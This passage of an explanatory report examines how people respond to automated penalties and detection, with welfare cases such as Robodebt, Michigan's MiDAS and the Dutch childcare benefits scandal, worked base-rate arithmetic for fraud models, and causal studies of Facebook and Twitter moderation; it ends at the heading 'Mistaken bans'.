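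These were partners rather than authorities, but the result gives no reason to think that people disregard a penalty because a machine might impose it. It does suggest that an office that automates its dealings with claimants could lose some goodwill that penalties alone won't restore.

Detection may be different, because people have to guess how a machine catches them. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) gave participants a private random number and paid them more for reporting a higher number. Either a person or a machine then checked the reports, and participants caught lying paid a substantial penalty. When the researchers explained how the checking worked, the amount of lying did not differ significantly between the human and machine auditors.

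When the checking was opaque, people lied more to the machine. They also lied more to an opaque machine than to one whose checking rules they knew. Small exaggerations became rarer, and participants tended either to tell the truth or to claim the maximum. A small lie may make little sense when people don't know what a machine looks for, since it could be as risky as a large one.

The experiment shows that keeping fraud detection secret can backfire, possibly by increasing the worst lies. Offices often keep it secret because they reasonably worry that people will game it, but a benefits office could publish what it checks and how often without revealing which claims it will examine next. Each participant made only one report, so the experiment can't show what claimants would do after a year of dealing with the same system.

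In *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022), participants predicted verdicts in legal cases with limited evidence. They expected computer judges to be stricter than human judges, convicting more often whether the evidence was a witness's testimony or a general statistic.

Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, asked 209 people how well a sentence would discourage others. Some read about a sentence of two hours of community service for refusing to pick up dog waste, and others about a year in prison for setting a fire that burned ten hectares of forest. Either a judge or an AI program had chosen the sentence. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the AI's sentences at 4.46 on average and the judge's at 4.14. The difference was statistically significant for the dog waste but not for the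 fire. It didn't seem to arise because participants thought the AI was fairer, since they gave the AI and the judge similar fairness ratings.

That is weak evidence of deterrence. Students recruited their friends and relatives as participants, and 71% of those who read about the AI were women, compared with 48% of those who read about the judge. The participants were also guessing how other people would behave. More importantly, by the deterrence formula, a reputation for strictness deters people only if they expect the machine to distinguish the guilty from the innocent. People who think that software convicts on thin evidence may not expect that.

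### Bad news from a machine

Research on fairness gives more contradictory results. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) compared workplace decisions by an AI system with the same decisions by a person, in six experiments with 2,794 participants. The decisions included settling a dispute between employees, allocating resources and assigning blame. When a decision went against them, participants thought it was fairer and reacted less negatively if the AI had made it, mainly because they saw the AI as unemotional and so were less likely to suspect that it was biased against them.

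RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* describes a survey experiment in which Americans judged algorithms more harshly than people for identical decisions about employment and unemployment, and were more likely to see the algorithms' decisions as unfair and prone to error. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, describes two experiments in which people also thought proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human one.

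Several differences between the studies could account for this, including whether participants were judging a loss of their own. Choi and Chao asked participants to imagine that the decision affected them, and someone who has just lost a dispute has a reason to wonder whether the manager disliked them. A member of the public with no stake may think first of stories about faulty software.

People's reactions may also depend on how much freedom the human had. A manager who settles a dispute can be biased, so an unemotional machine has an advantage. In Locci and Massoni's game with one known rule, the observer could only apply the table, and the machine seemed no fairer than the person. When a human observer could be lenient and was, the person seemed fairer than the machine. So people may like machines as protection against bad discretion but still prefer a person who uses discretion well.

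The stakes may also matter, though no study here isolated their effect. Grolleau and colleagues found an effect in their story about dog waste and none in their story about a year in prison, but the stories differed in much besides the size of the penalty. In surveys about criminal justice, respondents tend to prefer human decision-makers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a 2018 poll in which 56% of Americans thought it unacceptable to use an algorithm to assess the risk posed by people up for parole, while 42% accepted it. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), however, found that consumers preferred an algorithm in a range of everyday situations, mostly for practical reasons. Someone who wants an instant decision on a loan might still want a person to decide on a prison sentence.

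Finally, people's responses depend on whether anybody mentions bias. When Choi and Chao reminded participants that AI can be biased, the AI's advantage in perceived fairness shrank. They also cite research in which people who expected discrimination preferred an algorithm to a person, until they learned that it had been trained on earlier human judgements. That preference could help explain why members of ethnic and racial minorities were more open to AI judges in a 2024 American study described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, although people generally preferred human ones. Those with the most reason to distrust human judges may have the highest hopes for AI, but the audit of LLM sentencing showed that those hopes can be mistaken.

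People sometimes prefer a machine to make a decision even when they have no clear reason to fear human bias. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) had pairs of participants earn money through luck, effort and talent, then choose whether a person or an algorithm would divide it between them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, whether or not the person had information that could lead to favouritism. Yet participants were slightly more satisfied with the divisions that people made, even after the researchers controlled for how the money was divided.

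So what people say they prefer in advance is a poor guide to how they will feel about the result. Participants tolerated a division that followed a recognisable principle of fairness, such as equal shares or rewards for effort, even when it wasn't their own. They were most dissatisfied with divisions that followed no such principle. Dividing earnings isn't punishment, but the finding probably applies to both. A claimant who thinks lateness shouldn't be penalised may put up with a 5% cut that follows from a stated principle, but not with a figure that nobody can explain.

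The office that uses a machine can also change how people see it. Chen and colleagues found that a hearing before the AI judge and decisions that people could interpret each narrowed the fairness gap, much as research on procedural justice would predict. Human involvement has a similar effect. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, people read about government decisions in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. They rated fully algorithmic procedures as the least fair, but rated an algorithm under light human supervision as fair as a fully human procedure. They most liked procedures that combined an algorithm with a lot of human involvement.

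### Acceptance without justification

The machines in most of these studies decided very little. Researchers wrote the rules that the computers applied in Locci and Massoni's game and in Hangzhou, and the AI judges in the dog-waste and forest-fire stories were only described in a questionnaire. The supposed machines in Makovi's study were people. Chugunova and Luhan's algorithm is an exception because it learned from how earlier participants had divided money, but it imposed no penalties. DeepMind's vote-winning rule is still the closest test of how people react to something a machine designed.

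A claimant who accepts a 5% cut from a computer is accepting a rule that a person chose. If an LLM had written the whole penalty schedule and decided that late forms should be penalised at all, the claimant might react quite differently. People might not notice, though, because a published table looks the same whoever wrote it.

Even strong acceptance would not show that a sanction is justified. A 60% cut for submitting a form one day late would be just as disproportionate if claimants took it calmly because a machine had no grudge against them. Choi and Chao's results make this a practical problem, because their definition of acceptance includes not challenging the decision. If people contest a machine's penalties less often, more wrongful penalties will stand, and the fall in appeals will look like an improvement to the office.

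If a light human check makes a procedure seem as fair as one run entirely by humans, an organisation can also appear fair with little effort, even if the supervisor never catches a mistake.

Officials may also escape blame by handing penalties to a machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision makers who caused harm could avoid punishment more easily if they had delegated to a machine rather than to another person. A manager who expects complaints about a harsh schedule thus has a reason to delegate it to software and exploit the responsibility gap to avoid blame.

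A benefits office shouldn't judge its penalties by how few people complain. It could instead fully investigate 200 randomly chosen penalties each month, including those that nobody appealed. If 30 were wrong and only five of those claimants had objected, the office would know that the other 25 had accepted a penalty they should never have received.

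## Automated enforcement in welfare

Welfare agencies were using software to penalise people long before LLMs could draft penalty schedules. Most of this software was simple and applied rules that people had written. When it was wrong, claimants lost rent money and tax refunds. Courts and public inquiries later worked out in detail what had happened.

The best-documented cases are failures, because a program that corrects payments for ten years without trouble does not lead to an inquiry or a class action. This biased sample is useful for understanding how automated enforcement goes wrong, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens.

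### Robodebt

Australia pays income support every fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt, the government looked for past overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported with the yearly totals their employers had given the tax office.

A yearly total doesn't show when the money came in, so the software spread it evenly over the period of employment, which was often the whole year. Suppose someone earned A$1,300 a fortnight from July to December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Their $16,900 in earnings, spread over 26 fortnights, comes to $650 a fortnight. They now appear to have hidden $650 in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150,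 the software calculates an overpayment of $250 a fortnight and a total debt of $3,250, although the person owes nothing.

Income averaging is accurate for people who earn a steady wage all year, but they seldom need income support for half the year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about the method in 2017. He is quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* as remembering that he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

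*Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) reprints the overview chapter of the report by the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses. According to the chapter, compliance officers before Robodebt reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers when they had paid the wages. Robodebt's planners wanted nearly 867,000 reviews covering three past years, with as little staff time as possible. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week.

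In the letters, the department told people to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or couldn't supply better figures, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. This reversed the burden of proof, because recipients had to disprove a debt that the department had never established. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. Staff had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the pilots, so the department could have foreseen that most debts would be based on averaged income. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had such debts, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

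The software handled detection and much of the collection, but people chose the averaging, the burden of proof and a 10% penalty on top of the debt. The penalty was a sanction because it presupposed that the recipient had failed to report income. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for charging it. The penalty therefore implied a judgement that nobody had made, and this did not require AI.

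Robodebt went on for years despite having many formal safeguards. In 2014 government lawyers advised that income averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging in others, and this was easier because the decisions weren't published. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information, and ministers then cited the report against their critics. In 2018 outside lawyers drafted an opinion that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised. The government abandoned the practice only in November 2019, after two people had taken it to court and its own Solicitor-General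 had advised against it.

Each appeal could correct only one of the hundreds of thousands of debts affected by Robodebt's averaging error. Appeals could have stopped the scheme only if someone had been required to apply each ruling to everyone in the same position.

The government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from a package of which Robodebt was the largest part. It instead refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than $2.4 billion and reports that some recipients went without food or died by suicide. In June 2026, a federal judge approved a further $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. They should get the money by the end of 2026, according to AAP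 News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies which automate decisions offer a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended that they stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly provides otherwise. Disclosing the rule might have helped most, because people who had lost a job partway through a year could have spotted the mistake.

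### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further than Robodebt's debt notices by determining that people had intended to cheat. It began handling unemployment claims in October 2013. When it flagged a claim as suspicious, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. One yes-or-no question, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The questionnaire didn't explain why the agency suspected the claimant.

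The software inferred intent from the answers. The federal appeal ruling *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023) explains that certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply. But people fail to reply for many reasons. Of the four claimants who reported on day 19, the one in hospital would have been the least likely to answer and therefore the most likely to be labelled a fraud.

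Many people never saw the questionnaire because MiDAS examined claims going back six years and sent its questions to online accounts that former claimants had no reason to check. According to the claimants' account in an earlier ruling in the same case, published by vLex, their benefits then stopped at once, and they owed the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount. Someone overpaid by $1,000 would have owed $5,000 before interest.

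State law set that multiple, and the software only applied it. In Becker's model, a total of five times the gain suits an authority that catches one cheat in five. But the model doesn't fit honest mistakes, so the multiple made sense only if the agency could tell mistakes from fraud.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes how staff re-examined every fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed.

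| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The completed review found an error rate of 85% for the software alone and about 70% for all cases together, or some 44,000 wrong findings. Press reports often give the rate as 93%, a figure from an earlier, partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered at the time. Dale (2023), then the agency's director, still used the 93% figure in a letter to the state's auditors.

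None of these people had appealed the finding, so an office that treated a failure to appeal as a sign of guilt would have been wrong seven times in ten.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. So the system was much better at finding overpayments than fraud, and it would have done far less damage if it had only asked for the money back. The investigators' lower error rate suggests that human involvement helped, although investigators may have received different kinds of cases. Even with an investigator involved, nearly half of the findings were wrong.

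Grant Bauserman's case shows how little a prompt appeal could achieve. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He appealed online in time, but six months later the agency took his tax refund. At the end of September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits and had concealed nothing, and then returned the money.

Bauserman and others sued, and in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or the law already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older balancing test and denied damages in this case. The ruling allowed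 the case to proceed without deciding whether MiDAS had violated the constitution, and the state settled later that year for $20 million. The state did the most harm by omitting a simple safeguard, which was to make sure that people knew of the accusation, and the grounds for it, before they lost any money.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software was used mostly to select people for investigation. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model that gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had little way of noticing when the model was wrong. The Dutch data protection authority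 fined the tax authority €2.75 million that year, partly for this use of nationality.

The way the authority recovered money ruined families. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the costs had to repay the entire benefit for the year. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for the last €200 of their share owed the full €10,000, fifty times the amount in question. Much of that sum was a sanction, though the authority presented it as recovery of money the parent had never been entitled to.

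Officials made this all-or-nothing rule through their interpretation of the law. The country's highest administrative court agreed with them for years, until it decided in October 2019 that the authority could recover less. The authority had wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

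The model and the rule did different kinds of harm, though the scandal is often told as a story about a racist algorithm. The model discriminated by sending foreign parents to more checks, and the rule bankrupted parents over missing receipts. Together they gave foreign parents a higher chance of a ruinous penalty. Banning the model would have ended its discrimination but left the penalty in place, which also bankrupted many parents who came under suspicion in other ways, for example because officials were investigating their childcare agency. With a proportionate rule, a parent with a small gap in their paperwork would have owed a few hundred euros, although the model would still have discriminated in choosing whom to check.

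### Why most people flagged may be innocent

The value of a risk model depends on what share of the people it flags have broken a rule. That share can be small even with a good model, because fraud is rare.

Suppose a welfare office has 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest ones. About three in four of the 6,500 people flagged are innocent.

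In general, if a share *π* of claims is fraudulent, and the model flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of the honest ones, the share of flagged people who are guilty is

*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The same model gives very different results depending on *π*, which statisticians call the base rate.

| Fraudulent claims | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
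|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 36% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 75% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 93% |

This detector scores very well on the deterrence formula because it is 16 times as likely to flag a guilty person as an innocent one, but it is still a terrible basis for a penalty. Its accuracy does not reveal this problem, since a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 98% of the claims in the 2% example.

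The model is still very good at choosing whom to check. An office that checked 6,500 claims at random would expect to find 130 frauds, and with the model it finds 1,600. Whether flagging three innocent people for each guilty one is acceptable depends on what the office does next. If a caseworker spends ten minutes comparing two records and the claimant never hears about it, few people would object. If the office freezes payments until claimants prove their innocence, 4,900 honest people may miss a rent payment.

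A human check reduces wrongful penalties but does not eliminate them. Suppose investigators clear nine in ten of the innocent people flagged and confirm nine in ten of the guilty. The office then penalises 1,440 guilty people and 490 innocent ones, so about one penalty in four is wrong. If the office ran the model every month and each month's mistakes were independent, 46% of honest claimants would be flagged at least once a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall on the same people repeatedly.

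### Secret scores and a fair model

Another Dutch government system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined records such as those on work, taxes, benefits and housing, and reported people who seemed more likely to be committing fraud. Authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government kept the model secret, partly so that people couldn't adapt their behaviour to it.

In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim. They objected that nobody outside the government could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated, and that people might never learn that it had reported them. SyRI imposed no penalties itself, and any sanction would have come from the agency that received the report. The court nevertheless found that a risk report had a significant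 effect on a person's private life, so by that reasoning an authority must justify reporting someone as a risk, even if no sanction follows.

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025 with the city's cooperation. The developers left out nationality and gender, and chose a kind of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score. They also consulted outside experts and a council representing claimants, which opposed the project.

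Tests on past cases showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers adjusted the training data, and the gap shrank. When the city ran the model on real applications for three months in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems, and the city dropped it.

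The model treated nationalities differently even though nationality had been left out, because other characteristics can be correlated with it. It also passed its tests on old cases but failed on new ones. But the city had decided beforehand to run a trial, measure errors by group and stop if the results were bad, so nobody went years without a benefit because of a biased model, as parents had under the childcare scheme. This is probably the most useful precedent in the section, though few offices would be as willing to spend money on a system and then abandon it.

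### The case for automation

Agencies have good reasons to want software, including the amount of money involved. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says* reports that the pandemic overwhelmed the state's unemployment system, which paid out $39 billion to 3.5 million residents. At least a tenth of that was improper, and the state was unlikely to recover most of it. Improper payments include mistakes as well as fraud. Fraud is also becoming easier to automate. In *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*, Graham (2026) quotes an official of the US Social Security watchdog, who observed that criminals are turning to AI just as the government is.

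Claimants can gain from better checks too. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that British claimants received £4 billion less than they were entitled to, while the government overpaid £9.5 billion. A program that compares records could find underpaid claimants as well as overpaid ones. It could also catch overpayments in the first month, before they build up over years into debts that may be impossible to repay.

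People also make errors. Australian staff, who checked 20,000 files a year before automation, missed some overpayments, and Michigan's investigators upheld thousands of false accusations. To be fair, a system should be compared with the staff it would replace or assist. Amsterdam made this comparison, but the other authorities didn't do so properly before they started using their systems.

These arguments support using software to find errors and to send the most doubtful claims to a person first. They don't support an automatic 10% penalty or a program that infers intent from silence, and an agency could get most of the savings without either.

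### Choosing Universal Credit claims to review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026). Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department says that staff will make all the decisions. Claimants under review may have to send in documents such as bank statements, and the department can suspend the payments of those who don't. An honest claimant who is selected therefore faces some inconvenience and worry, and could have their payments suspended if they miss the letter.

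Official documents give a mixed picture of what the department knows about such models. In October 2026, a Member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of these referrals staff had upheld, and how the results differed between groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures but stated that the department doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the test, since a model can select a claim for review and a person can then refer it to the fraud team, though the distinction may not matter much to the claimant.

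An older model looks for fraud in requests for advances, which are loans that tide people over until their first payment. Schofield (2025), the department's top civil servant, told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Staff had rejected about 7,000 of the requests it flagged. The letter doesn't give the number of flagged requests that staff approved, so readers can't work out how often the model was wrong. The department also doesn't check advances at random, so it doesn't know how common fraud is. It estimates that fraud in 2024/25 was between nothing and £60 million.

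The department's wider claims need similar care. The same official had told MPs that targeted reviews of Universal Credit initially returned £7 for every £1 spent. In a later letter, Schofield corrected this, saying that the department had expected that return. Benefit fraud has fallen from 3.0% to 2.2% of spending since 2022, which the department credits to its controls as a whole. Because these figures are shares of spending, they can't simply be used as the base rate for claims, and they also don't show what any model contributed.

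The Department for Work and Pensions has given differing accounts of bias in its AI. An official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* said that checks on a group of its models had found nothing of concern. But Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that the department admitted to MPs that its AI was biased. In December 2024 the Guardian published details of an internal assessment that had found significant differences in the advances model's outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

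The model being tested is much safer than MiDAS because it doesn't set penalties, and a caseworker reviews each claim it picks before the claimant can lose anything. But there is little evidence that it picks the right claims. To test this, the department could also select some claims for review at random, and publish the share of each group that turned out to be correct. If the two shares were similar, the model would be no better than random selection.

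### Food assistance under financial pressure

A new federal law is the main reason American states are adopting AI for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million people buy food. From October 2027, states must start paying part of the cost of benefits unless their error rates are low (Lieb 2026, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*). The error rate is the share of benefits paid above or below the correct amount, mostly by mistake. Nine states have rates low enough to be sure of owing nothing at first.

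A state's share will be 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on its error rate. For a state that distributes $2 billion a year in benefits, each increase adds $100 million a year. The national error rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, just above the 10% threshold for the highest share, so a slightly lower rate could save some states a great deal of money.

Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes the tools states have bought. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, checks for inconsistencies before a caseworker approves an application. It carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in possible errors, an average of less than $9 per review. Nevada spent about $1 million on software that gives cases a risk score. The supplier reports that the software helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. West Virginia is installing the same software, and Florida has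 set aside $4 million for machine learning.

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say caseworkers still make the decisions. None of these systems designs a sanction, and a check before payment can prevent a debt from arising. Nevada says its software has not led to any wrongful denials or delays. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct application. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked the state for evidence that the tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) found that advocates were worried about a general lack of evidence that safeguards exist.

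The greater danger may be the error-rate target itself. When a state wrongly refuses a family, the family gets nothing, but states measure such mistakes separately from the main error rate, and they don't affect what a state owes. A caseworker who isn't sure about a flagged application can therefore protect the state's budget by repeatedly asking for more documents until the applicant gives up. The incentive is the same as for a punisher who earns a bonus, except that the whole state gains.

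Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, defends the pressure on states and argues that the debate has overlooked the low-income households that improper payments affect most. This is fair, since underpaid families go short and overpaid families may have to return the excess. But CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* objects that a programme can be technically accurate and still fail to reach those who need it. Counting wrongful refusals in the rate that determines what states pay could address both concerns. Under the present law, training a model to lower the error rate would not penalise it for wrongful refusals.

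Michigan is the state to watch because it has already had problems with an automated system, MiDAS. MiCARA has a much more limited role than MiDAS had. It is not used to accuse anyone of fraud, and a caseworker sees each case before the applicant loses anything. But the state learned how often MiDAS was wrong only by reviewing tens of thousands of cases by hand, after people had already been penalized.

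## Automated enforcement on social media

Social media companies penalise people on a far larger scale than welfare agencies do, and software makes most of the decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created and funds the Board, a panel of human rights experts that reviews its moderation. Having a comment removed is usually much less serious than losing a welfare benefit, but platforms record what users do next, so researchers can measure how automated penalties change behaviour.

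### From a score to a strike

On Facebook, a program called a classifier scores each new comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break a rule, such as the ban on inciting violence. In 2022, according to *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023), Facebook hid a comment from anyone using the default settings if its score passed one threshold. If the score passed a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment at once and warned its author.

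A deletion can also add a strike to the author's record. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the usual penalties on Facebook:

| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | The same for 3 days |
| 9 | The same for 7 days |
| 10 or more | The same for 30 days |

People who keep breaking the rules after that lose their accounts. Strikes expire after a year, but according to Meta's *Counting strikes*, the company can disable an account for a single very serious violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation.

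Meta's staff wrote this penalty schedule, and software mostly applies it. In 2022 a second deletion could bring a one-day suspension. The following year Meta moved most such penalties to the seventh strike, partly because the Oversight Board had pressed for more proportionate ones. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023), then Meta's head of content policy, explained that the company sometimes penalised people by mistake, for example for joking that they were going to kidnap a friend they were taking to dinner. Bickert also reported that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. That doesn't prove that warnings work, since many of these people might have behaved just as well without one.

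A long ladder of penalties protects people from random errors. Suppose someone posts five comments a day, and the classifier wrongly deletes one harmless comment in 1,000, with a strike each time. They would get about two undeserved strikes a year on average, and their chance of reaching seven strikes in a year would be only about 0.3%. But if they write in a dialect or about a subject that the classifier misreads ten times as often, they would average about 18 strikes a year, enough for the heaviest penalties. The ladder also gives no protection when a single violation is enough for a ban.

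Meta also lets users clear a first strike for some violations by completing a short lesson on the rule. According to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*, millions of people have removed strikes this way. A benefits office could offer the same option to a claimant who misread a deadline.

### What happens after a deletion

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared Facebook users whose comments scored just above the threshold for deletion with users whose comments scored just below it. The comments in the two groups are nearly identical, but Facebook is much more likely to delete those above the threshold. If later violations drop sharply at the threshold, the deletions probably caused the drop. Comparing users whose comments were deleted with everyone else would be misleading, because people who write threatening comments differ from people who don't.

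Facebook can still delete a comment that scores below the threshold if users report it, and other systems can prevent the deletion of one that scores above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if that chance rises by 50 percentage points and later violations fall by 0.05 per user, each deletion prevents an estimated 0.1 violations.

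The researchers used 412 million comments that American adults posted in the summer of 2022. For each thread, and separately for each user, they took the first comment close to a threshold and counted what followed.

| | Later comments that Facebook hid or deleted | All later comments |
|---|---|---|
| Threads of up to 20 comments, just below the threshold | 1.5 | 27.7 |
| Estimated effect of a deletion | −0.9 | −13.2 |
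| First-time offenders over 7 days, just below the threshold | 0.23 | 13 |
| Estimated effect of a deletion | −0.12 | −4.6 |

Deletion roughly halved first-time offenders' violations over the next week. These users also commented about a third less, but that effect had faded by the end of four weeks, while the reduction in violations lasted, so they hadn't simply left or stopped commenting. Other participants in short threads also broke the rules less, but the researchers found no clear effect on participants in longer threads.

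Repeat offenders were also suspended from posting for a day. In the week after the suspension, deletion reduced their violations by about 0.11, almost the same as for first-time offenders, who got a warning but no suspension. This gives no sign that the suspension added much, but it doesn't prove the suspension was useless, because the two groups are different people.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later behaviour, possibly because users were warned only when a comment was deleted. Those whose comments were hidden may not have known they had done anything wrong. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding might still work at a different threshold, and it does keep borderline comments from some readers.

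This is strong causal evidence that an automated sanction can change behaviour, but only for comments near the threshold. The study can't show what a permanent ban does. It also measures rule-breaking by the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so some users may have learned to avoid detection rather than to follow the rules. The Oversight Board mentions that people write "unalive" instead of "dead" to get past moderation software. One of the three researchers worked for Meta, which was probably necessary to get the data.

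### Fair treatment and the right result

According to the theory of procedural justice, people who feel fairly treated should break fewer rules afterwards. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) tested this by surveying people who had recently broken Twitter's rules on hate, abuse or self-harm. Twitter had made each of them remove the offending tweet before they could use the site again. The researchers found that 22% of them broke a rule again in the next 90 days.

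Twitter users who thought the process was fair were less likely to reoffend, but the relationship was weak. Perceived fairness and past violations together explained only about 3% of the variation in reoffending. The result is also only a correlation, since someone who respects rules may both rate Twitter as fair and behave better, with neither causing the other. Only 5.6% of those who saw the survey invitation started the survey.

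An earlier study on Facebook, which Katsaros and colleagues cite, found a similar correlation and added a randomised test. Some users whose posts Facebook had removed got a message stressing the fairness of its procedures, and they broke the rules less often afterwards than users who got no message. This shows that the message reduced rule-breaking, but it doesn't test the effect of fairer procedures, since the procedures were the same for both groups.

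The survey's most useful finding may be the reasons people gave for breaking the rules. About a third thought their tweet was appropriate, 18.5% said they were defending themselves or someone else, and one in ten had lost their temper. Only 1.6% admitted wanting to harm someone, though others may have been unwilling to say so. A quarter either thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure, even though Twitter had just told every respondent that they had broken one. Harsher penalties would do little to deter people who don't know the rule exists.

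Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, studied how much users' view of a moderation decision depends on who makes it. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each about controversial posts. Each decision was attributed to a different source: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. The researchers chose at random whether each post stayed up.

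On a legitimacy scale from 5 to 25, participants rated the experts 1.8 points above the algorithm and 1.7 points above the jury. Ratings for the algorithm and the contractors did not clearly differ. When participants compared the four directly, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial, but only 30% trusted it most and 34% trusted it least.

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. On Twitter, by contrast, people's sense of fairness was more closely tied to how the company had treated them than to whether they agreed. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues deliberately chose posts that divided opinion, or because their participants were judging other people's posts. The experiment can show that a label such as "expert panel" changes opinions, but it did not measure whether people would obey the rules more.

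### Mistaken bans

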